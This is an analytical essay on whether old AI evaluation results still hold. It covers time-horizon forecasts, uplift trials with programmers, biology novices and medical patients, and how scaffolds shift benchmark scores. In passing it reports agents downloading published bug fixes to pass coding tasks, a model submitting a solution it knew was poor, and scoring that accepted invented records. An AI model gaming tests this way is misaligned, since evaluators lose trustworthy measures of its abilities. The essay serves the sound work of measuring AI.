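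A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit those three best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI cautions that several changes happened within a few months, including the use of more computing power when models are run and more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The analysis can't separate their effects.

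A forecast from before such a change misses both the jump and the faster growth. Models without reasoning improved by 6 index points a year, while the frontier later improved by 14. A forecaster who extended the slower trend from September 2024 would have been 8 points too low after one year and 12 after eighteen months, and the initial jump would have added to the error. By Naam's rule of thumb, 12 points correspond to a time horizon about five times as long. Adding more old models to the data wouldn't have helped, because their scores contained no information about the new trend.

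Pimpale and colleagues fitted nearly all their forecasts to models from before the change, and they warned that reasoning models might bring faster progress than they had forecast even with high elicitation.

Using a curve that bends upwards only partly solves the problem. Epoch AI found that several accelerating curves predicted later models about equally well, so it couldn't determine the rate of growth from its data. Some of those curves would give very different predictions further ahead. One of the eight candidate curves, a hyperbola, reaches infinity at a finite date.

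The fourth measure, based on the programming benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such restricted conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which made a change in pace hard to detect. If WeirdML really does differ from the other three measures, the acceleration also changed how hard tests are relative to one another, and a forecast that treats their relative difficulty as fixed would be wrong for that reason too.

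The trend may already be changing again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the increase to AI's help with research, while Naam cites work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes much of it to greater spending and other inputs.

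People outside the company would have had difficulty seeing this change. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no change in the underlying pace. The acceleration became visible when unreleased models were included, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A forecaster who has only public results may therefore be extending a trend that has already ended.

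Both speedups and slowdowns in progress are hard to predict. In early 2026, one analysis expected doubling times to return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027 as the quick gains from reinforcement learning ran out. METR's November estimate of the doubling time was 3.6 months, which showed no sign of that slowdown.

### Which old failures remain?

The most direct way to check whether a failure persists is to repeat the test on a newer model. When ARC Prize did this with ARC-AGI-3, using the same standard setup, newer models overcame most of the failures seen in March.

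Another rerun concerns what models can do without writing out their reasoning. The research project *Think Fast* had measured this with a collection of short tasks and used results from models released between 2019 and April 2026 to forecast future performance. Its median forecast was that the time horizon without written reasoning could exceed seven minutes by 2028, and it estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

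*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses the same tasks to estimate the horizon of GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, at between eight minutes and an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. The model had passed the forecast for 2028 within months and may have reached the one for the end of the decade.

Astra did much better on tasks that need several steps in sequence, such as logic puzzles, following a chain of references through a list, and the Sally-Anne test, which asks where a character will look for an object that someone moved while she was away. An older model's poor results on those tasks would have predicted Astra's results poorly.

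Current models still have other weaknesses. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks from METR's November tests that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had only just added these tasks, so there are no older scores to show whether models are improving at them.

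A weakness can also return in a newer model. In a review of GPT-6.2 Astra, Mowshowitz writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants, a fault that had seemed to be gone. This is one reviewer's impression, based partly on other users' reports, but it is a reason not to assume that each new model keeps all the strengths of the last.

In *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter argues that models' scores stop being useful much sooner than observations about the kinds of problems models have. In the Oxford health study, which Reiter uses as an example, people who used GPT-4o identified a relevant medical condition in 42 to 54% of cases, compared with 34 to 40% for people who used Cohere's Command R+. Reiter considers that comparison uninteresting because it doesn't show that a later OpenAI model will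 beat a later Cohere model.

Reiter gives more weight to the finding that people who used none of these models, but could search the web, did better than those who used any of them, at 55 to 67%. The most interesting finding is that every model performed much better when researchers gave it the medical scenario directly than when a person had to explain it. The models had the medical knowledge, and the difficulty was in the conversation. Reiter argues that a problem like this, shared by several models, may indicate a fundamental limitation of the technology.

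The reruns don't fit that last argument well. In March every leading model failed at ARC-AGI-3, which looked like the kind of shared limitation Reiter has in mind, yet six months later the failure had largely disappeared. Reiter says only that a shared failure *may* be fundamental, and also warns against assuming that newer models have overcome an old problem without good experimental evidence. But when several models fail in the same way, that is weak evidence that their successors will too, because companies release models at similar times and often train them with similar methods.

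Reiter's argument works better for findings about what causes a difficulty. The health study showed that a model can do well on a test of medical knowledge and still fail to help the person asking, so such a test can't replace an experiment with real users. This remains true even if newer models communicate much better, and only further trials with people can establish whether they do.

The failures that disappeared in the two reruns were on tasks whose answers a computer can check, which are the easiest tasks for companies to train models on. The remaining weaknesses involve judging what is useful or what someone wants. Epoch AI makes a similar distinction when it warns that its evidence of acceleration comes mostly from mathematics and programming. These cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that an old failure is most likely to be out of date if a computer could have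 checked the answer.

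## What do trials with human participants show once the tools have changed?

Evaluators can rerun many benchmarks on a new model within days or weeks, but an uplift trial, which compares people working with AI to people working without it, takes months from recruitment to analysis. During that time, the AI in the trial either stays the same and falls behind what people outside the trial are using, or changes partway through, which makes the result an average over several systems.

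| Participants | AI tools | Data collected | Paper dated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced programmers | Mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | February–June 2025 | July 2025 |
| Novices in a biology laboratory | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, with new ones added midway | June–August 2025 | February 2026 |
| Members of the public with a medical scenario | GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ | August–October 2024 | February 2026 |

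The paper on the laboratory trial came out nearly eight months after the first session. At the rate Kinniment and colleagues estimate for 2026, the length of the software tasks that frontier models can complete more than quadruples in that time.

The tools available to the comparison group change as well. Most people in the medical trial's comparison group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted. By 2025, the laboratory researchers had to block AI summaries in search results to keep AI out of their comparison group. A repeat of the medical trial today with the same instructions might compare AI users with other AI users.

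### METR's programmers in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran with 16 programmers, who had worked for an average of five years on the large open-source projects they maintained. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, programmers could use any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help.

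Across the trial's 246 tasks, programmers took an estimated 19% longer per task on average when they could use AI than when they couldn't, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, judging by the programmers' own forecasts, and the 19% estimate corrects for this.

The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Even after finishing, they believed that it had cut it by 20%.

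Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. Some concern the AI. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. Others concern the programmers, who knew their projects so well that AI could add little, and who were too optimistic about when it would help.

The programmers in the trial mostly used models that were then at the frontier. According to the paper, later models might speed up the same people on the same kind of work.

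### The follow-up and the missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025. During that year, more programmers had taken up agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out longer jobs on their own. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones contributed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives separate estimates for the returning and new programmers.

| Trial and group | Programmers | Change in time with AI | Interval |
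|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither group's result rules out the possibility that AI made no difference. The change from +19% in the first trial to −18% is harder to explain by chance, since the two estimates are about 2.3 standard errors apart if they are independent and the intervals are 95% intervals. But the trial can't show what caused the change, because the ten participants who returned had newer models, more autonomous tools and more practice, and they may also differ from the six who didn't return.

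Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, call the new data an unreliable signal of how AI affects productivity, mainly because of selection effects. More programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those surveyed, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

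An invented example shows how this biases the result. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI doesn't help with six of them and cuts the other four to 15 minutes each. All ten take 600 minutes without AI and 420 with it, a reduction of 30%. If the programmer withholds three of the four tasks that AI speeds up from the trial, the remaining seven take 420 minutes without AI and 375 with it, a reduction of 11%. If the programmer withholds all four, the trial finds no effect.

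Random assignment doesn't correct for programmers withholding tasks from a trial, because those tasks are never randomized. Programmers have more reason to withhold tasks as AI gets better at them, so the measured effect could stay flat or shrink while the tools improve.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people who disliked working without AI. Some participants were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI on it, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the longest ones, work without AI would look faster than it was. Others ran several agents at once, or did unrelated work while waiting for one, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks AI probably helped these programmers more than the estimates suggest, but considers the data only very weak evidence of how much more.

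The blogger TFD (2026) used METR's public data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* to examine how the speedup from AI varied between tasks and between programmers. The average speedup was 6%. It was 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour and 5% on the rest, and the programmer who gained most had an estimated speedup of 25%. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and programmers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those that gained most, which raised the overall speedup to about 20%.

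This supports METR's explanation, since the tasks programmers were most tempted to withhold are the kind on which AI helped more. The 20% figure is much less reliable. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger difference, and reported no margins of error. The withheld tasks may also have been unlike any in the data. Finishing a 20-hour task in two hours, for example, cuts the time by 90%.

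METR suggested several new designs, such as shorter and more intensive trials with higher pay. Another was to assign each person to work either with AI or without it for the whole trial. This second design would give participants less reason to withhold particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part.

### What METR has found since

METR's later evidence comes mostly from surveys and company records, and it suggests larger gains. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. That would mean a 67% cut in time, far more than either group's estimate in the trial. When asked about the value of their work instead, respondents gave median estimates of between 1.4 and 2 times the value without AI.

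Such estimates may be too high. In the early-2025 trial, the programmers' impressions were off by about 40 percentage points. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier error, reported the smallest gains. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR, which reviewed the company's data that autumn, considered the polls very weak evidence.

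Speed and value also differ because people change what they work on when AI speeds up some tasks. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and changing code. A document takes an hour with or without AI, while a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. Without AI, the engineer produces four documents and 0.8 of a code change a day. With AI, the same work takes 4.8 hours, which is a speedup of 1.67 times. But an engineer who still splits the day equally now produces four documents and four code changes, which would have taken 24 hours without AI, so the speedup on the new mix of work is threefold. Under the note's assumptions, the value of a day's work rises by a factor of about 2.24, which is between the two speedups.

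The calculations use the same tool and differ only in the list of tasks. Two trials a year apart can therefore give different results partly because participants in the later trial choose different work.

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used this figure to calculate that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' output, assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with the estimate.

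Evidence from other companies suggests that the amount of code written can be a poor measure of finished work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms, comparing those that adopted AI tools at different times. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, agents increased the amount of code by 30%, but the number of completed tasks and features didn't change significantly. Colleagues still had to review the code, and the time from submitting a change to merging it rose by 49%. A better model might write code that needs less checking, but the gain would still depend on how firms organise reviews. By March 2026, 95% of the firms had adopted agents, which leaves researchers few firms without them for comparison, the same shortage METR faces.

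### Novices in a biology laboratory

Many worries about AI and biology concern people with little training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 such people, mostly undergraduates. They worked alone for eight weeks on laboratory tasks that model stages in producing a virus. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet.

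The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the filters that screen for dangerous requests turned off. They started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 came out in time for the last 12 of the 39 sessions, and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five.

Four people in the group with AI (5.2%) and five in the group without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Because so few people succeeded, this is weak evidence that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

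The AI group did better on other measures, including 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. An analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. A very large average benefit is therefore unlikely for these people and these models, but a doubling of the chance of success is still possible.

Hong and colleagues themselves raise the objection about outdated models, and "Mid-2025" in their title limits the claim to that period. They point to newer systems built for biology that make fewer errors, and they expect novices to get better at using AI. For both reasons, they say their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst that frontier models could make possible.

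Some of the difficulty came from how people used the models. Although the models could interpret images, 40% of the AI group never uploaded one. People who used AI more didn't do better on the only task where enough people succeeded to make the comparison. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are better learned by watching someone than by reading instructions. Some of the difficulty also came from the models, which often gave wrong answers on one of the core tasks.

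Novices gained more from AI on work they could do at a computer. The closest comparison, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%.

### Members of the public with a medical problem

The Oxford-led health study that Axios and Reiter discuss tested a different skill, getting useful advice from a conversation. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK scenarios written by doctors and randomly assigned them to use one of the three models or whatever they would normally use at home. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

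When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models managed less than 34.5% and 44.2%, and were no better than the comparison group at choosing what to do. (Reiter's range of 42 to 54% for GPT-4o users matches a different measure in the paper, the average number of relevant conditions each response named, which is higher because a response could name several.)

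The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions between users and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they had the whole scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. When a model did mention a relevant condition, the user left it out of the final answer about half the time. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users were poor at picking the right ones.

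Bean and colleagues respond to the concern about old models by accepting that their results are only a lower bound and that newer models will probably score higher on medical tests. They doubt that higher scores will necessarily help real users, and their data partly support this doubt. Working alone, the models they tested already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, so a perfect model would gain only about five percentage points, far less than was lost when people consulted the models in conversation. The models had much more room to improve in choosing what to do, which they got wrong over 40% of the time even when given the full scenario.

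### What depends on the model and what on its users

The differences between the three models in the medical trial hardly affected how well their users performed. When tested without users, Llama 3 chose the right course of action 49% of the time and GPT-4o 65%, yet neither model's users did significantly better or worse than the comparison group. Command R+ mentioned relevant conditions in conversation most often, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions.

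The difficulty in conversation still depends partly on the model. A newer model could ask about missing symptoms or state more clearly which condition is most likely, and people might then do much better without learning any new skill. The models also gave opposite advice to two users who described the same emergency in very similar words, and practice would not have protected the user who got the wrong answer.

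The size of an uplift effect is therefore the finding most likely to go out of date, and METR's results for returning programmers suggest that even its direction can reverse within a year. Findings about how people work with AI are likely to last longer. Programmers misjudged how much time AI saved them, and novices struggled to recognise wrong answers. A better model doesn't automatically correct either problem, although experience might.

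A new trial could separate the effect of newer models from the effect of changes in how people use AI by giving some participants an old model and others a current one. Llama 3 would suit a repeat of the medical trial because its developer released the trained network, so researchers can still run it. Any difference between the two groups would come from the models. A difference between today's Llama 3 users and those of 2024 would suggest that people had changed how they use AI.

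## How much does the scaffold change a result?

Changing only the scaffold, the software around a model, can nearly double the model's score or barely change it. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in a scaffold called CORE-Agent and 78% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, on a test of reproducing the results of scientific papers. But when METR measured the same model's time horizon, the result in Claude Code was about the same as in a much simpler scaffold. An old failure is weaker evidence about current systems if large differences like the one on CORE-Bench are typical.

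### How a scaffold affects a score

A coding scaffold runs a loop. It sends the model instructions, a list of tools and a record of the work so far. The model replies with an action, such as a command, and the scaffold carries it out, adds the result to the record and sends everything back. The loop ends when the model submits its work or reaches a limit.

A scaffold's tools determine what a model can attempt. The minimal scaffold mini-SWE-agent offers only a command line, while Claude Code adds tools for searching and editing files. Strong models may not need the extra tools. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code and, in a separate test, the command line. Each time, the number of tasks Claude Opus 5 solved, out of 45, changed by at most one.

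Scaffolds also have to manage the record as it grows, because a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once. Claude Code and OpenCode, another coding scaffold, summarise old material automatically. In mini-SWE-agent, an attempt ends when the record no longer fits. This happened to Qwen3.8-27B in 11 of 45 attempts at hard programming tasks, but it probably lowered the score only slightly, since the model mostly failed the same tasks in the other scaffolds. Context management mattered much more on ARC-AGI-3, where it added 25 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

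METR's scoring code rejected some correct answers from Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold, because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and METR had to score them again. The adapter, which is the code that connects a scaffold to a test, can change a score even more than formatting. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

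A scaffold can also lose points when the model reaches the maximum length for a single response and stops partway through. Claude Code then prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode doesn't. With Qwen3.8-27B on 445 programming tasks, 34 OpenCode attempts ended this way and 33 of them failed. Those failures make up about 7% of the tasks, and OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points, though the model might have failed some of those tasks anyway. When Liu and Han raised the maximum length and repeated the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. This is consistent with the limit causing some failures, but the increase could be chance.

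A scaffold's rules for stopping affect what kind of failure an evaluator sees. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, an ICML workshop paper, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds. In OpenHands, the models accepted a plausible but wrong solution in 14 of 100 attempts. They never did this in Goose or OpenCode, where failed attempts more often ended with the model giving up or running out of time.

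A scaffold's instructions can also make a model perform worse. Claude Code prompts models to keep to-do lists, and in one of METR's runs Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help. People normally use both scaffolds interactively, so stopping to report back may be what the user wants, but an automated test has no user to tell the model to continue.

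### Six experiments with different answers

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) used questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the model fixed and tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding scaffold from Alibaba.

| Test | Scaffolds compared | Models | Largest gap for one model |
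|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench, 45 tasks | CORE-Agent and Claude Code | 4 | 36 points |
| Time horizon | A general scaffold and the model developer's own | 2 | not significant |
| Terminal-Bench Pro, 50 tasks | Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands | 2 | 8 points |
| GAIA, 139 questions | ReAct and two scaffolds that plan separately | 5 | 28 points |
| SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks | 35 releases of Qwen Code | 1 | 16 points |
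| SWE-bench Verified, 45 hard tasks | Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode | 7 | 14 points |

METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again, and Codex with Triframe, which has copies of the model propose and rate several actions before carrying one out. To check whether any differences were due to chance, METR bootstrapped the results, resampling them many times and recalculating the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it may have been slightly worse, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The test could have missed a modest difference in either direction.

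### What explains the disagreement?

Both the CORE-Bench and METR comparisons include Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, so the difference in their results must come from the tasks or from the scaffold that Claude Code was compared with. CORE-Agent gives more detailed instructions than ReAct, which leaves most decisions to the model. The team that runs CORE-Bench suggests that these instructions helped weaker models but held back stronger ones. It also suggests that the Claude 4.5 models are better tuned to work with Claude Code.

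| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Neither suggestion fits all four models, because Sonnet 4 gained 14 points in Claude Code even though it was the weakest in CORE-Agent and came before the 4.5 series. Whatever the cause, anyone with only the CORE-Agent scores would have concluded that Opus 4.5 was worse than Opus 4.1. Scaffolds can therefore become outdated too, and testing a new model in an old scaffold can hide an improvement.

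Opus 4.5's score rose again, from 78% to 95%, when the team corrected the grading of eight tasks and removed one that nobody could complete any more. Such errors had been hard to notice when the best systems scored about 20%. Some became apparent because the model had solved tasks by correct methods that the grading hadn't allowed for, so the better scaffold also helped expose faults in the test.

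Some models may show large gaps between scaffolds because they were tuned to one of them. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on examples from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved to another. But Liu and Han found little sign of this in their own results for Claude Opus 5.5. The model solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On a larger set of 391 tasks, it scored about two points higher in Claude Code, with an interval of roughly zero to four points.

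#### Differences in tools

The 28-point gap on GAIA comes from Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 56% on the harder questions in ReAct and 84% in a scaffold that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. Differences in tools may account for much of this gap. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor instead. The third scaffold, which writes a plan and then carries it out, had the same tools as the planner-actor-rater scaffold. In Starace's statistical model, those two scaffolds have almost equal advantages over ReAct for Opus.

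The 28-point gap also excludes attempts that failed because of a fault in handling web pages from Anthropic's interface. This fault mainly affected the two scaffolds with the search tool. Counting those attempts as failures reduces the gap to 14 points.

Starace also turned reasoning off for every model, partly to save money. This could change the comparison, because a scaffold that requires a model to plan may replace some of the reasoning the model would otherwise do. Liu and Han found a similar interaction when they turned reasoning off for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by two or three points in the other two scaffolds, differences that are small for a set of 45 tasks.

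Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. On the easier questions, excluding faulty attempts, the gap between scaffolds did shrink, from 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. The scaffold may matter less once a task is easy for a model, but these results are no reason to expect newer models to be insensitive to it on tasks that are hard for them.

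#### Chance

Running the same model twice in the same scaffold also changes the result, and most comparisons don't measure how much. Liu and Han reran their tests with nothing changed. On the 45 hard tasks, the median pair of repeated runs had different outcomes on 13% of the tasks, as did the median pair of runs in different scaffolds. Changing the model changed the outcome on 26%.

At that rate of disagreement, a test with 45 tasks detects a 13-point difference between scaffolds only about half the time. A test with 445 tasks detects a difference of about five points 80% of the time. The largest gap in Vats and Golev's experiment could easily be chance, because it was eight points, or four tasks out of 50, and they ran each combination only once.

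A difference between scaffolds can be statistically significant in one run and absent in another. When Liu and Han first ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 tasks, its scores with the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other. In a second run, it scored 3.4 points lower with mini-SWE-agent than with OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

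Chance probably also explains much of the variation between releases of Qwen Code. *Don't Blame the LLM*, a blog post about the study, reports scores from 23% to 39%. Each release made two attempts at 50 tasks. If repeated attempts disagreed as often as in Liu and Han's reruns, the best and worst of 35 equally good releases would typically differ by about 11 points, compared with the 16 observed. Releases with more new features tended to score higher, but this was one of 22 factors that Ben Sghaier and colleagues examined, so it may be a coincidence.

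The clearer result is the lack of significant improvement over the 35 releases, although the later ones used nearly twice as many tokens and more than twice as many tool calls. The ten-minute limit on each attempt may have put these busier releases at a disadvantage. The study never changed the model, so it can't support the blog post's conclusion that when an agent gets worse, the cause is almost always the scaffold and rarely the model. It does show that a product can behave differently while its model stays the same. The scaffolds that Ben Sghaier and colleagues surveyed change quickly, with Codex averaging 12 releases a week and OpenCode 18.

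#### Combinations of model and scaffold

Some scaffold effects are larger than chance would explain but apply only to particular models. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs on the hard tasks, but the gap was under two points on the larger set. A scaffold's advantage with one model or set of tasks is therefore poor evidence about its advantage with others.

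The experiments suggest that switching between well-developed coding scaffolds usually changes a score by a few points. On Liu and Han's larger set of tasks, every model scored at least 88% as high with its weakest scaffold as with its best, compared with the 53% that Gringras and Salahshoor allowed for a poor scaffold. Opus 4.5 had a loss that large in CORE-Agent, but such losses aren't typical of scaffolds people use every day. Scores may drop more in studies that use hastily written scaffolds.

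### Costs differ more than scores

Vats and Golev found that scaffolds differed much more in token use than in success rate. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose used about 28,000 tokens for each task solved and OpenCode used about 1.15 million, roughly 40 times as many. The ratio was similar with the other model, MiniMax M2.5.

The true ratio is probably smaller. Goose's total averages about 750 tokens per turn, even though a scaffold normally resends its instructions and the growing record each turn. In mini-SWE-agent, whose instructions are very short, the instructions and tool description alone take 800 tokens. Goose's count may therefore omit some of the repeated text. Vats and Golev consider the ratio robust, but they also say that differences in token accounting probably contribute to it.

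Liu and Han calculated costs from each model's price list. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest and brought no detectable gain in success. With Claude Opus 5.5, the difference in cost was under 10%. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at every step, but a scaffold that sends less isn't always cheaper. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used more tokens in the simpler mini-SWE-agent, where it needed 141 steps per task, compared with 104 in Claude Code. If evaluators set a token limit, a model will reach it sooner in a scaffold that uses more tokens, which can lower its score.

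### When the scaffold does part of the task

Some scaffolds give a model tools and also make important decisions for it. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case. In the paper's test, ComtradeBench, an AI agent must collect trade records from a service that sometimes fails and sometimes returns duplicates. The original scaffold retried failed requests, collected every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. The frontier models Claude and Kimi both averaged 97.5 points, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

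The scoring was also flawed because it checked the form of the submission and the agent's description of its work, so invented records scored as well as correct ones. Zhang and colleagues then left all the decisions to the model and compared the records it submitted with the true ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores of eight models now ranged from 0 for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B to 0.974 for Claude Fable 5. The models still tied when only the scoring changed, because the scaffold was making decisions for them, and the original scoring still hid their failures when only the scaffold changed.

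Zhang and colleagues propose that a score supports a claim about a model only if the model makes every decision the claim covers. If the scaffold handles retries, for example, the test can't show that the model can decide when to retry. But removing the scaffold's help can make the test depend on an extra skill. The weakest models may have scored zero partly because they now had to write out the full set of records themselves, as well as make good decisions about them.

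Results from a scripted pipeline can still be good evidence about a system that includes the same pipeline. If a company's product automatically retries failed requests, for example, the model doesn't need to. The results are weaker evidence of what someone with only the model could do, because that person would have to write the pipeline or rely on the model to come up with the method.

*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the difference between carrying out a method and finding one. It gave AI agents a pool of 665,000 training examples and asked them to choose the 10,000 that would best improve a small model. The agents could train the model on a selection, see the score and try again. With no further guidance, Claude Code running Opus 4.7 averaged 33.7 on the tests, slightly better than published selection methods at 33.2 and 33.3.

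The agents were good at running these experiments but tried few new ideas. In one session of ten attempts, Claude Code switched to a new kind of method only twice and spent most of the others adjusting how many examples it took from each source. Giving the agents a list of strategies or access to research papers didn't solve this. They explored more when the scaffold required them, at every attempt, to cite an earlier method, implement it and adapt it. An agent under those rules combined two techniques into a selection method that beat published ones while using a tenth as much data.

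The scaffold didn't supply the winning combination, so the agent did more than follow a script. But the result shows what the model can do when it has to follow a research procedure. The unguided sessions are better evidence of what it does when it chooses its own approach, and an evaluator who reported only the scaffolded result would overstate how well the model does unguided.

Worked examples in the prompt, called demonstrations, can give away even more if they overlap with the test. Suppose a model can solve 40% of 50 tasks on its own. If its prompt includes solutions to ten of them, it can copy those and solve 16 of the other 40, for a score of 52%. The extra 12 points wouldn't carry over to new tasks. Evaluators can detect this by comparing the demonstrations with the test items, or by separately scoring the tasks that don't appear in the demonstrations.

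Internet access can leak answers in a similar way. In Liu and Han's early runs, 71% of attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix for the bug they were supposed to repair. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked access to everything except the model.

### Why a ranking can survive a change of scaffold

A better scaffold can raise every score without changing the order of the models. Suppose two models complete 40% and 60% of tasks in a plain scaffold, and a better scaffold multiplies each model's odds of success by 2.7. Their scores become 64% and 80%, so the stronger model is still ahead. But if only the weaker model runs in the better scaffold, it appears to be the stronger one, with 64% against 60%.

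Rankings also become unreliable when a scaffold helps some models more than others. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measure this using generalizability theory, a method from the study of psychological and educational tests. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between models and how much depends on the choice of tasks and scaffolds. If every model attempts the same tasks in the same scaffolds, the reliability of the ranking is

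V_M / (V_M + V_IM/n_i + V_MA/n_a + V_e/(n_i n_a))

Each V is a variance on the log-odds scale, and n_i and n_a are the numbers of tasks and scaffolds. V_M measures how much the models differ on average across tasks and scaffolds. V_IM measures how much their relative strengths change from task to task, and V_MA measures how much they change from scaffold to scaffold. V_e is the remaining variance, including luck on a single attempt. A reliability of 1 would mean that the observed differences between models didn't depend on the choice of tasks and scaffolds.

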